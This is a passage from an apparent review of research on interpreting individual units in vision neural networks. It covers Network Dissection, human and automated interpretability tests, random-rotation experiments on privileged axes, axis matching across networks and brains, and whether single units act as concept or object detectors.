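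Within a network, the labels progress from simple features to whole objects, as Zeiler and Fergus had seen. The labels also depend on the training task. Training on scenes led to more detectors than training on objects, as in Zhou and colleagues' comparison. Self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks that need no human labels, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. One of them, trained to add colour to grey images, had almost no colour detectors, as expected given that its input contained no colour. By contrast, a network trained to write captions had many object detectors.

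Better accuracy did not always come with more detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent but greatly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate the axes, which lowers the count even when the network's outputs stay the same.

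A unit's label can also change when training continues. When a network trained to recognise objects was trained further to recognise scenes, 139 of the 256 units in its fifth layer kept their labels and 117 changed, including one that went from white dogs to waterfalls. The old and new concepts often looked alike, with 47 pairs sharing a type of shape, 31 a texture and 18 a colour. So a unit labelled "dog" may depend heavily on a simpler feature that dogs and waterfalls share, such as a white, streaky surface.

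### What the score leaves out

A unit that responds consistently to something Broden has no label for will still score badly, a limit that Bau and colleagues acknowledge. A low number of detectors in a layer could therefore be due to missing labels as much as to units that respond inconsistently.

The method also keeps only the best label for each unit. In GoogLeNet, one unit responds to both horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jets. Suppose a unit's mask covers 100 pixels, 40 on horses and 40 on dogs, and each animal covers 200 pixels in all. The IoU for "horse" is 40/(100 + 200 − 40) = 0.15, and "dog" scores the same. "Horse or dog" scores 80/(100 + 400 − 80) = 0.19. The longer description fits better, but Network Dissection would report only one animal. Longer descriptions still need some penalty, because a description with enough "or"s can fit almost any unit.

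The label also leaves out the unit's weaker activations, but a factorised reading has to cover every activation. In a map of 13 by 13 positions, the top 0.5 per cent is less than one position per image on average, so the label describes only a few peaks.

### Predicting what a unit will do

Researchers can also test whether people understand a unit by having them predict its response to new images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) does this with a task that needs no list of concepts. A participant sees nine images that activate a GoogLeNet unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chooses which of two new images also activates it strongly. When the examples were photographs, participants were right 92 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from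 guessing.

Borowski and colleagues included the photographs only as a baseline for feature visualisations, which are synthetic images that a program makes by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels to increase the unit's activation. These images are supposed to isolate whatever causes the response, but participants were only 82 per cent accurate with them and took about 3.7 seconds longer than with photographs. Experts in convolutional networks did no better than other people. When participants saw a single strongly activating example and no weak ones, accuracy fell to 73 per cent with a photograph and about 65 per cent with a synthetic image.

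A high score doesn't necessarily mean that participants could have named a concept. Borowski and colleagues themselves looked through the hard units and were often surprised that people had found the right image.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) ran a harder test in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They covered a different square in each of two copies of an image and asked people which copy still activated the unit more. To answer, people need to know which part of the image matters. Those who saw no examples were right 60 per cent of the time, presumably because they guessed that the main object was important. Nine synthetic images raised this to 67 per cent, and nine photographs did about as well. This gain of only six or seven points suggests that people who can recognise the images that strongly activate a unit often don't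 know what in them the unit responds to.

Both experiments used GoogLeNet. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) had people do the original task for 767 units from nine networks. The largest network had 89 million parameters, compared with GoogLeNet's 6.8 million. Two were versions of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images to match images with their captions. Accuracy with photographs was about 80 per cent for every network, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Larger models and more training data did not make single units more predictable. In the two CLIP models, however, later layers scored clearly better than early ones. This pattern was much weaker in the same designs trained on a million images.

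The same experiment gives the best evidence about weaker activations. Participants had so far chosen between two images from the extreme ends of the unit's range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the task for two networks with slightly less extreme images, taking the strong one from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as examples and came close to chance with synthetic images. It was lower still at the 95th percentile. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because the activations form a single smooth distribution, without a separate cluster at the top. But a smooth distribution can still include responses to more than one concept, since a unit could respond very strongly to lamps and fairly strongly to bells. Either way, the strongest examples did little to help people recognise images that still activated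 the unit more than almost all others.

Even the 80 per cent is partly an artefact of the task. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which should reveal almost nothing about what activates it. People were still right 60.0 per cent of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, probably by ruling out whichever new image resembled the weakly activating ones. In the 2023 experiment, people had scored 83 per cent for the ResNet and 80 per cent for the transformer. Subtracting the new baselines puts the transformer ahead, at about 26 points to the ResNet's 23. Subtracting the full baseline may be too severe, since knowing what a unit ignores tells us something about it, but that knowledge is not enough to give the unit a label.

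### Letting a program take the test

Human answers cost too much to cover whole networks, so several researchers have replaced the participants with a measure of image similarity. An early version by Klindt and colleagues agreed only moderately with people's choices, and best in the early layers of a ResNet-50. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used a newer measure that its makers had tuned on human judgements. Let s⁺(q) be the average similarity of a new image q to the strongly activating examples, and s⁻(q) its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If q₁ is the correct choice and q₂ the wrong one, the program's probability of choosing correctly is

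p = σ(α·[(s⁺(q₁) − s⁻(q₁)) − (s⁺(q₂) − s⁻(q₂))]),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and α is a constant fitted to a small sample of human results. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such choices.

These scores correlate with human accuracy at 0.80 across units, about as high as the noise in the human data allows. In a test on new data, the program selected the units it rated easiest and hardest in two networks. People who then did the task found the first group easy and the second hard, as predicted.

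Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel later scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet scored highest, and more accurate image classifiers tended to score lower (a correlation of roughly −0.5). Most of the difference between networks came from their worst units. Some networks had a distinct group of units that scored barely above chance.

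This is compatible with the detector counts, in which ResNet beat GoogLeNet, because a wide layer can have detectors for many concepts and also many units that nobody can make sense of. Such a layer has a high count but a low average.

A high average score can also come from very simple units. When the researchers followed a ResNet-50 through training, its average score was above chance before training began, because the random units responded to colour. The score peaked at about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined as the network became more accurate. They suggest that simple detectors for colours and shapes probably gave way to more complex ones. If so, some of the most predictable units are predictable because they represent only simple features.

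### Labels in free text

More recent tools write a label as a phrase or sentence instead of choosing it from a list. Hernandez and colleagues, and separately Oikarinen and Weng, automatically generated text descriptions from a unit's most activating images, and Kalibhat and colleagues used CLIP to find such descriptions. Free text is not limited to 1,197 concepts and can mention horses and dogs together. Testing is more important for these labels because a fluent description can still be wrong.

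A good description has to fit the images that activate the unit, and the unit has to respond to other images that fit the description. "Lamp" may meet only the first condition for a table-lamp unit. It fits every image that strongly activates the unit, but the unit may hardly respond to a ceiling lamp.

Colin and colleagues devised tests that bear on both points. They showed people nine strongly activating images with the responsive regions highlighted, along with a synthetic image. Some participants then clicked where they expected a response in a new image. Others wrote a short description and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. To score a description, the researchers cut out the most responsive part of each of the nine images and used CLIP to measure how similar these crops were to the text. They also measured how closely different people's descriptions agreed. The scoring would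 work equally well for descriptions written by a program. However, it uses only strongly activating images, so it could not reveal the mistake about the ceiling lamp. The clicks come closer to revealing such a mistake because they test a prediction about a new image.

Colin and colleagues tested six vision transformers. They studied directions found by sparse autoencoders (small networks that rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a learned dictionary) because they considered single units too likely to mix concepts. On a scale where chance is 50, participants' clicks scored 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images, 79.7 for CLIP and 71 for DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. Descriptions agreed most for the transformer trained on labelled images and least for DINOv2. Yet participants were more confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features than in those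 of any other model's, with an average confidence rating of 3.68.

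## Whether the unit axes are special

Colin and colleagues' doubts about single units are part of a debate that began in 2013, mainly about whether a unit is any easier to interpret than a random direction in the same activation space.

### Random directions and random rotations

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared unit axes with random directions. For each unit i, they found the held-out images with the highest response f(x)·eᵢ, where eᵢ is that unit's axis. They then replaced eᵢ with a vector v of random weights and found the images with the highest f(x)·v. They did this for AlexNet and for a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. In both networks, the top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the top images for a unit. In the digit network, for example, the top images for one unit shared diagonal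 straight strokes, and those for one random direction shared loops at the lower left.

Szegedy et al. concluded that "it is the space, rather than the individual units, that contains the semantic information". They compared this with word vectors, in which directions capture relations and analogies but single entries are unlikely to mean anything, because the vectors work equally well after a rotation. If they were right, the labels that Network Dissection gives to units would not show that units are special, because almost any direction would get a label.

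Bau and colleagues tested this prediction. If most directions are interpretable, replacing a layer's units with the same number of other directions should change which concepts Network Dissection finds, but not how many. If training aligns concepts with units, the number should fall. They took the 256-unit fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes and multiplied its activation vectors by a random rotation matrix, Q. Rotation preserves every length and angle, so only the axes used to describe the activations change. The rotated layer had 80 per cent fewer unique detectors than the original.

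The rotation loses no information, because a network can multiply the rotated vector by Qᵀ, the reverse rotation, and then continue exactly as before. Later layers can also adapt to the rotation through training. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* reports an experiment that froze the convolutional layers of a scene network and retrained the layers above them. The network reached 51.7 per cent accuracy when the retrained layers received a rotated input and 51.9 per cent when they received an unrotated one. A network's performance is therefore weak evidence of whether its units are interpretable.

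Bau and colleagues also applied the rotation gradually. A rotation in 256 dimensions consists of ordinary rotations in 128 separate planes, each by its own angle. Raising Q to a power α between 0 and 1 multiplies all these angles by α. If Q turns one plane by 80 degrees, Q^0.25 turns it by 20. The number of detectors fell as α increased, so the result is not peculiar to the full rotation. Slightly rotated axes keep some of the units' interpretability.

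However, this does not show that the unit axes are the best ones. A 256-dimensional space can be rotated in 32,640 independent planes, one for each pair of units, and a random rotation combines turns in all of them. A carefully chosen rotation might increase the number of detectors even though random ones reduce it.

### Whether the two findings conflict

Szegedy and colleagues judged by eye whether the few images that most activated a direction had something in common. Bau and colleagues counted how many directions matched a concept from a fixed list across a whole dataset. Both results can be correct, because a direction's top images can have something in common even if the direction doesn't reliably detect any concept.

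Coherent top images are in fact easy to obtain. Take the combination code for coloured shapes, whose four units each detect one combination perfectly, and an arbitrary direction with these weights:

| Image | Weight on its unit | Response along the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Red circle | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Blue square | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Blue circle | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The top images are all blue squares, so they look as coherent as those of the blue-square unit. Nearly every random direction would give an equally tidy result, because one of its four weights is bound to be the largest, even though the unit axes in this layer are special. Random directions also look coherent in any layer where similar images form tight clusters, since the highest responses along a direction then tend to come from a single cluster. Szegedy and colleagues' experiment therefore can't show whether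 a layer's unit axes are special.

Judging by eye is also lenient, because allowing an "or" in the description makes it easier to find something that ten digits have in common. For example, one of their random directions responded to an upper straight stroke or a lower round one, and one of their units responded to an upper round stroke or a lower straight one.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* compares the best single unit for each of five concepts with the best direction after a random rotation. For most of the concepts, the unit had both more consistent top images and better overlap with the labelled regions. The two ways of judging disagreed for heads. The rotated direction's top images also looked highly consistent, but the direction matched the labelled heads less well than the unit did over the whole dataset.

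Bau and colleagues' count has its own weakness, since it could miss a rotated direction that responds consistently to something not on the list. It could miss units for the same reason. The missing concepts could explain the 80 per cent drop only if they matched rotated directions far more often than units, and nobody drew up the list with either in mind.

Even top images provide some support for units when a program compares them. Klindt and colleagues took every pair of units in an early layer of a ResNet-50 and added their standardised activations, which gives a direction midway between the two. They then measured the similarity of its five top images. Most sums had less similar top images than the better of the two units had alone, although a good fraction had more similar ones. (Comparing each sum with the better unit favours the units, so this is only moderate evidence.)

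Part of the drop in detectors probably comes from a loss of sparsity. A ReLU unit is often at zero and only occasionally high, which suits a concept like "lamp" that appears in few places. A random direction has 256 weights whose squares add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16 in size. If the lamp unit has an activation of 10, it changes the weighted sum by only about 0.6, and the other 255 units can easily outweigh it. The sum is rarely zero, and its highest values often come from chance combinations of units.

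Sparsity can't be the whole explanation, because a sparse unit could still respond to nothing that people can name. But Bau and colleagues compared the units only with random directions, which are almost never sparse, so we can't tell from their test whether other sparse directions would be as easy to label as the units.

Related evidence comes from language models. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) trained linear predictors to recover grammatical and semantic features from a layer's activations. The predictors concentrated their weights on fewer units with the original axes than after random rotations. This shows that the predictors' weights are sparser in the original axes, not that the units are active less often.

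The units were not the best directions available, at least in the layer that Klindt and colleagues examined. Directions towards the centres of clusters of activation vectors had more similar top images than the units did. This gap existed before training, so it cannot depend entirely on what the network learned.

### Why a network might favour its unit axes

Training can favour the unit axes only if something sets them apart from other axes, as ReLU does by acting on each unit separately. Suppose the weighted sums in a two-unit layer are (1, −1). ReLU turns them into (1, 0). Rotating the sums by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). This differs from (1, 0), so applying ReLU along the rotated axes changes what the layer computes.

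It therefore matters whether one rotates a layer before or after its non-linearity. The retraining experiment with the scene network rotated the activations after the ReLU, where the next layer's weighted sums can absorb the rotation. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, instead rotated the sums before the non-linearity. They used a small convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 92 per cent accuracy. They rotated the first layer, froze it and retrained the rest, then did the same with the second layer, and so on.

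Retraining could not make up for these rotations. The error increased about as much as when the researchers gave the frozen layers random, untrained weights. The damage was greater in later layers. A network with non-linearities thus cannot use just any set of axes, even after retraining.

A privileged basis does not guarantee that each unit will represent a concept. Elhage and colleagues say it only encourages features to align with units, and they think superposition pushes features out of alignment.

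Some layers lack a privileged basis of this kind. In a transformer, each block adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, and no activation function acts on the stream's entries individually. In a common vision transformer, the stream has 768 entries per patch, and the argument from activation functions gives no reason to interpret them one at a time. The argument does apply to the hidden units inside each block's multilayer perceptron, a small network with its own activation function.

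Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested whether the activation function itself causes the alignment. Bird trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, with unusual activation functions that act along chosen directions instead of the unit axes. In one example, a layer of 24 units had 48 such directions. Bird then pictured a spotlight at the origin of the activation space, turning through the plane between two of the chosen directions. At each angle θ, the method records the share of activation vectors d that fall inside the beam:

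share(θ) = (number of vectors d with d̂·b(θ) ≥ ε) / (number of all vectors)

Here b(θ) is the beam's direction, d̂ is d scaled to length 1, and ε sets the beam's width. With ε = 0.9, the beam includes vectors within about 26 degrees of its centre. If the activations cluster around certain directions, the share rises and falls as the beam turns.

In the trained networks, the share peaked at the directions along which the activation function acted, not at the unit axes. There was no such pattern before training. Bird had put no activation function immediately before the measured layer, so the clustering must have come from what the earlier weights had learned. This is stronger evidence about causes than the rotation test, because Bird changed the privileged directions and the activations shifted to match. But the networks were small, and Bird notes that clustering over a whole dataset suggests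 a local code without proving it.

Klindt and colleagues gave a more formal argument for why ReLU might make some units interpretable. With three units, each sum can be positive or negative, so there are eight regions of activation space:

| Number of positive sums | Number of regions | What remains after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | All three values |
| 2 | 3 | Two values and a zero |
| 1 | 3 | One value and two zeros |
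| 0 | 1 | Only zeros |

In a region where only one unit has a positive sum, that unit's activation must carry all the information the layer keeps about how the images there differ. The researchers therefore predicted that units which are often active alone would be more interpretable. To test this, they measured how strongly each unit's activation correlated with the average activation of the others. As predicted, the images that most activated a unit tended to be less similar to each other when its correlation was higher.

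The argument relies heavily on sparsity. In a layer of 256 units, only 256 of the 2²⁵⁶ regions have exactly one positive sum, so a unit would almost never be active alone if the signs were random. The argument also doesn't ensure that all the images in a region share a concept. It explains why one unit might have to convey information on its own, but that information could still be a mixture of concepts.

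### Matching axes across networks and brains

If training picks out particular axes, separately trained networks might arrive at the same ones. Brown and colleagues checked this by pairing each unit in one network with a unit in another so that the paired activations correlated as strongly as possible overall. For networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images, the match stayed well short of perfect. It hardly changed even when they made the networks 32 times as wide. In all but the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. (A wide untrained layer contains so many random filters that most probably have a near twin in another such layer.)

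Two networks' axes were more alike when the networks shared early layers. They trained one network, copied its first few blocks into a second, froze those blocks and trained the rest of the second from new random weights. Freezing two blocks was enough to raise the match significantly, both in a convolutional network and in a vision transformer. Many sets of axes therefore work well, and a network's early layers seem to influence which one it ends up with.

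A match can be far from perfect and still be better than chance. The appropriate baseline here is a rotated copy of the same layer. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, point out that neuroscientists often compare representations by their geometry and disregard what each neuron responds to. One such method compares the distances between images, which a rotation leaves unchanged. In the coloured-shape example, suppose two networks each have a colour unit and a shape unit, so that their units match with a correlation of 1. Rotating one network by 45 degrees lowers the best correlation for each unit to 0.71, although the distances stay the same.

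Khosla and her co-authors developed a matching test of this kind in a paper released in 2024 and published in 2026. As de Varda and colleagues describe it, the test pairs each unit in one system with the best-correlated unit in a second system, then checks the correlation on new stimuli. It repeats this while rotating the second system step by step, much as in the Network Dissection experiment. In vision networks, hearing networks and the sensory areas of the brain, the original axes matched other systems better than rotated ones did, and came fairly close to the best match that any rotation could achieve.

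Pairing units one to one is awkward when one layer has more units than the other. Soft matching, a measure that Khosla and Williams introduced in 2023, allows a unit's weight to be divided among several partners. If one layer has two units and the other three, each unit in the first has a total weight of 1/2 and each in the second 1/3. The measure finds the division of these weights that makes linked units respond as similarly as possible. Because it compares individual responses, its score still changes when the axes are rotated. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* uses soft matching during training to push a network towards or away from the axes of a reference network. It hypothesises that such axes help performance when a layer has a non-linear activation function. Axes for faces or food in the brain might instead reflect how much those things matter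 to people, but networks with no such interests also develop units that respond to one class.

Recordings from a face area in monkeys give mixed evidence on whether the unit axes are special. In 2021, Higgins and colleagues compared 159 neurons from this area with 400 autoencoders whose training encouraged disentangled units. The more disentangled an autoencoder was, the better its units matched single neurons. Klindt and colleagues reanalysed the recordings and found the same relationship, but clusters of activity across many neurons tended to align with the autoencoders even better than single neurons did. In brain scans of eight people, clusters also matched better between people than voxels did. Voxels are the small cubes of brain tissue that a scanner measures, and each one pools many neurons, so a match between voxels is weak evidence about the axes of single neurons.

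By contrast, de Varda and colleagues found that across 12 language models, the original axes matched those of other models only slightly better than random axes did (an average correlation of 0.27 against 0.25), and much less well than the best rotation did.

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) explains mathematically why two networks' axes might agree. Suppose that at two successive layers, weighted sums plus constants can translate one network's pre-ReLU values into the other's. Between the layers, each ReLU unit creates a kink, an abrupt change in the slope of its effect on the next layer, where its pre-ReLU value crosses zero. The translation cannot add or remove kinks, so both networks must have them in the same places, and their units must therefore match apart from order and scale.

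This applies only to units that the task actually uses. Some images must put the unit's sum above zero and others below it, and the unit must have an effect on the next layer. The theorem then guarantees that

share of matched units ≥ m/d,

where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number of used units with which a network of that design can do the task well enough. A harder task raises m and so forces more units to match. But the guarantee weakens if a layer is wider than it needs to be. If a task requires 256 units and the layer has 768, at least a third must match.

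A second theorem makes weaker assumptions. If two networks have no redundant units and agree in this sense at their last layer, their axes must also match in the earlier layers, except at rare settings of the weights. Yamins and Nayebi say that tests are still needed of whether real networks are free of redundancy and whether training avoids the exceptions. The networks that Brown and colleagues widened were surely redundant, so their poor match doesn't contradict the theorem. For transformers, the theory predicts matching axes inside each block but none in the residual stream, where de Varda and colleagues found their small preference.

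The theory is about where units switch on and off, so it would hold equally well for units that nobody could describe. De Varda and colleagues likewise distinguish an axis that recurs in different systems from one that aligns with an interpretable feature. Suppose every network trained on the same images developed GoogLeNet's horse-and-dog unit. Its axis would then be as well established as possible, but a high activation still wouldn't show which animal was in the picture.

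## Whether one unit carries one concept

The horse-and-dog unit is not sufficient to show whether a picture contains a dog, and it is not exclusive to dogs. A unit can have one of these faults without the other. A unit that responded only to poodles' faces would be exclusive to dogs but would miss most of them. The unit 2c + s from the coloured shapes is sufficient to identify colour but is not exclusive to it, because it also depends on shape.

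### The counting argument

Fong and Vedaldi (2018) point out in *Net2Vec* that a layer usually has far fewer filters than the number of concepts a network might need for a complex scene, which is a reason to doubt that every concept has its own unit. AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer has 256 filters, while Broden, the labelled dataset behind Network Dissection, has 1,197 concepts. If the layer represents all of these concepts, it must represent at least 941 of them with combinations of filters or with filters that several concepts share.

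The layer may not distinguish many of Broden's concepts, because AlexNet wasn't trained to recognise them. The categories it was trained on avoid this problem. There are 1,000 of them, and everything AlexNet uses to sort images into them passes through the layer's 256 filters. To the extent that it sorts the images correctly, at least 744 categories must lack their own filter in that layer.

Even so, every unit in the layer could carry exactly one concept. The 256 units might represent 256 parts and textures, such as wheels, wings and fur, which later layers combine to recognise the 1,000 categories. Counting also can't show whether a unit labelled "lamp" detects lamps well, because that requires comparing the unit with the alternatives.

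### One filter against a weighted combination

Fong and Vedaldi's method, Net2Vec, measures how well the best single filter picks out a concept and how well a weighted combination of all the layer's filters does. One of its two tasks is segmentation, which means marking the pixels that belong to the concept:

1. Record each filter's activation map Aₖ(x) for every Broden image x, and find its threshold Tₖ as in Network Dissection.
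2. Turn each map into ones and zeros. The expression 1[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ] is 1 where filter k exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere.
3. Using training images for one concept, learn a weight wₖ for each filter, and compute at every position M(x; w) = σ(Σₖ wₖ · 1[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ]), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).
4. Mark the positions where M exceeds ½, and calculate the IoU (the overlap with the labelled pixels) on images that played no part in the training.

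Since σ(z) exceeds ½ only when z is positive, a position belongs to the mask only if the weights of the filters active there add up to more than zero. Suppose "dog" has a weight of +2 on a filter for furry faces, +1 on a filter for legs and −3 on a filter for manes. A position where only the first two are active gets a total of 3 and belongs to the mask. If the mane filter is active too, the total is 0 and the position doesn't belong.

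A single filter corresponds to a one-hot vector of weights. Fong and Vedaldi choose the filter that does best on the training images and score it on the same held-out images as the combination. Because a single filter is one of the possible combinations, an ideal training procedure would do at least as well on the training images with all the filters as with one. It would therefore be unsurprising for combinations to do better, and the size of the gain and the number of filters it takes are more informative.

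The other task, classification, asks only whether the concept appears anywhere in the image. The method averages each filter's activation over all H × W positions, without a threshold, and adds a constant b:

f(x; w, b) = σ(b + Σₖ wₖ · (1/HW) Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼₖ(x))

To test smaller groups, Fong and Vedaldi keep only the F filters with the largest absolute weights and learn new weights for them.

### What a single filter misses

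In an AlexNet trained on object categories, a combination of filters did at least as well as the best single filter for most concepts in every layer. The comparison covered 682 concepts for segmentation, which needs outlines, and 1,189 for classification.

| Convolutional layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| First | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| Second | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| Third | 84.0% | 85.0% |
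| Fourth | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| Fifth | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Most of the exceptions look like failures of training, so the segmentation column is weak evidence that later layers have more concepts with a sufficient unit of their own. In segmentation, the exceptions were mainly concepts with 10 to 100 training images, for which the weights overfitted, or objects that covered less than 1 per cent of the image. Later layers have coarser maps, which makes small objects harder to outline. In classification, Fong and Vedaldi count 133 exceptions in the fifth layer, and 103 of these concepts had at most 20 positive training examples.

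Combining filters improved performance two- to fourfold in networks trained with labels and five- to sixfold in self-supervised ones. Fong and Vedaldi infer that self-supervised networks use a more distributed code, which fits the small number of object detectors that Network Dissection found in them. A ratio can also be high because the single filters did very badly. Even for colours, which one might expect a single early filter to detect, combining filters improved performance up to fourfold.

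Most of the benefit came from a minority of the filters. In classification, performance on most types of concept stopped improving by about 50 filters, a fifth of the layer, and scenes needed only about 15. In segmentation, performance peaked at 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. These numbers are well above one filter per concept but well below the whole layer.

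On many images containing dogs or trains, the best single filter missed the concept altogether, with an IoU of zero, often because no activation passed the threshold. A score pooled over the whole dataset doesn't show these misses. Fong and Vedaldi sorted the remaining images by IoU and took one from each tenth of the range. The combination's masks for dogs and aeroplanes were informative even near the bottom of the range, while the single filter's masks made sense only nearer the top.

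For a few concepts, though, one unit does as well as any combination found so far. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, studied 105 parts of 16 kinds of object in an AlexNet trained to locate objects. They turned each peak in a filter's map into a guess at the box around a part. To combine filters, they pooled the guesses from a set chosen with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the best candidates so far. They scored the guesses by average precision, which reaches 100 only if the guesses include every instance of the part and the correct guesses all rank above the wrong ones.

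| Part | Best single filter in conv5 | Best combination found | Filters in the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's head | 58.2 | 58.2 | 1 |
| Person's hair | 30.6 | 30.6 | 1 |
| Bicycle wheel | 57.1 | 63.2 | 16 |
| Cow's head | 24.6 | 41.7 | 34 |
| Average of 105 parts | 19.0 | 24.2 | 18.8 |

Pooling all 256 filters gave a score of only 9.2, because irrelevant filters added false alarms. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as represented if the best combination scored above 30, and only 34 of the 105 parts did, even under generous conditions. They tested the filters on images from the network's own training set, looked only inside the correct object, and trained a correction that moved and resized each filter's boxes. Without the correction, the best single filters averaged 6.1. Yet when people judged the filters by the ten strongest images for each kind of object, 59 of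 the 105 parts seemed to have a filter. The researchers suggest that earlier studies found filters to represent parts so well because they looked at a few strong responses.

### Whether any hidden unit is an object detector

The choice of measure matters just as much for whole objects. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) applied several measures to the same AlexNet units, using 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly. One measure approximated Zhou and colleagues' criterion, under which a unit is a detector if more than three quarters of its 60 top images share a theme. By that standard, one unit in the sixth layer is an excellent detector of monarch butterflies, which appear in 59 of its 60 top images.

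But the dataset contains 1,241 monarchs, and they are spread over the unit's entire range of activations. Seventy-two of them don't activate it at all. To take account of misses and false alarms together, Gale and colleagues calculated

informedness = share of monarchs above a threshold + share of other images below it − 1.

The score is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a unit that is no more likely to respond to monarchs than to anything else. One monarch unit scored 0.82 at its best threshold, and another scored 0.91, the highest of any unit.

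Units with these high scores can still produce many false alarms, because monarchs make up only 0.17 per cent of the photographs. With an informedness of 0.91, up to 9 per cent of the other images could pass the threshold, which is about 65,000 images against at most 1,241 monarchs. So as many as 98 per cent of the images above the threshold could show something else. (Gale and colleagues put the share at over 99 per cent, slightly more than the score allows.) Raising the threshold until only the top 60 images pass removes nearly all the false alarms from the first unit, but it also excludes at least 95 per cent of the monarchs. A very high activation is therefore good evidence of a monarch, but most monarchs produce at most a moderate activation, which isn't enough to tell whether an image shows one.

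No unit had more than 8 per cent of a category's images ranked above every image from the other categories. Gale and colleagues also examined three units from GoogLeNet and VGG networks that had the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus", and none met the three-quarters criterion. The tests may disagree partly because Network Dissection checks whether the activation lies on a bus, whereas Gale and colleagues used the category of the whole photograph. A picture in another category could have a bus in the background.

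Gale and colleagues suggest that a unit could reasonably count as an object detector if, at some threshold, its hits outnumber both its misses and its false alarms. They conclude that none of the hidden units they studied is an object detector. But Bowers, a co-author, had earlier found units in small recurrent networks that responded more to every instance of one letter or word than to anything else. These units appeared only when a network had to hold several words in memory at once. A distributed code can then become ambiguous, as the three-unit toy code did when a picture showed two things. AlexNet identifies one object per picture, so its training creates less need for such units. Gale and colleagues caution that the recurrent networks were also much smaller, which could instead explain the difference.

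### Units that several concepts share

Exclusivity is harder to measure than sufficiency because it depends on how finely one divides concepts. Fong and Vedaldi counted how often each filter was the best one for a concept. About 15 per cent of the first layer's filters were the best for at least 20 concepts in segmentation, and a similar share were the best for at least 30 in classification. This is weaker evidence that concepts share filters than it appears, because there were more than ten concepts for every filter in that layer, so some filters had to be the best for many. The best filter for a concept may also represent it poorly.

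It helps more to look at what a filter responds to. One filter in the fifth layer picks out sheep, horses and cows, and Fong and Vedaldi describe it as selective for the torsos of pastoral animals. Under that description it carries a single concept, although Broden has no label for it. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found a less tidy case, a filter that responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. They allow that these may have something in common that people don't notice. (All three touch the ground, so "what the object stands on" might do.)

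They found this filter by asking two annotators about each of 256 filters paired with each of 16 kinds of object. For a given kind of object, on average 7 per cent of filters responded consistently to a part, 3 per cent to the background and 10 per cent to something else, such as a colour. Most of the rest had no identifiable theme. Zhou and colleagues had found a theme for about 60 per cent of units, but they showed people each unit's top images from the whole dataset. A unit that detects lamps would seem to have no theme if the annotators saw only its responses to cows.

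Newer models raise the same difficulty. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, a 2025 paper on models that process both images and text, describes one neuron that responds to doughnuts and carrots and another that responds to aeroplanes and airports. The second neuron carries two concepts, or just one if "aviation" counts as a concept. Some recent measures avoid this choice by comparing the images themselves. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) divides a unit's example images into two clusters and measures how much the clusters differ in meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures the similarity between all the images that activate a unit, including those that activate it weakly, and weights it by how strongly they do so.

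In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied how exclusively units respond to one concept as vision transformers grow, up to 5 billion parameters. They separated "Rosetta neurons", which have a counterpart in an independently trained model, from other units. Two units are counterparts if each is the other's closest match over the same images. They sampled units from both groups, showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each one, and asked whether the unit responded to one coherent feature. In larger versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, GPT-5.4 judged that more of the Rosetta neurons did, and fewer of the other units.

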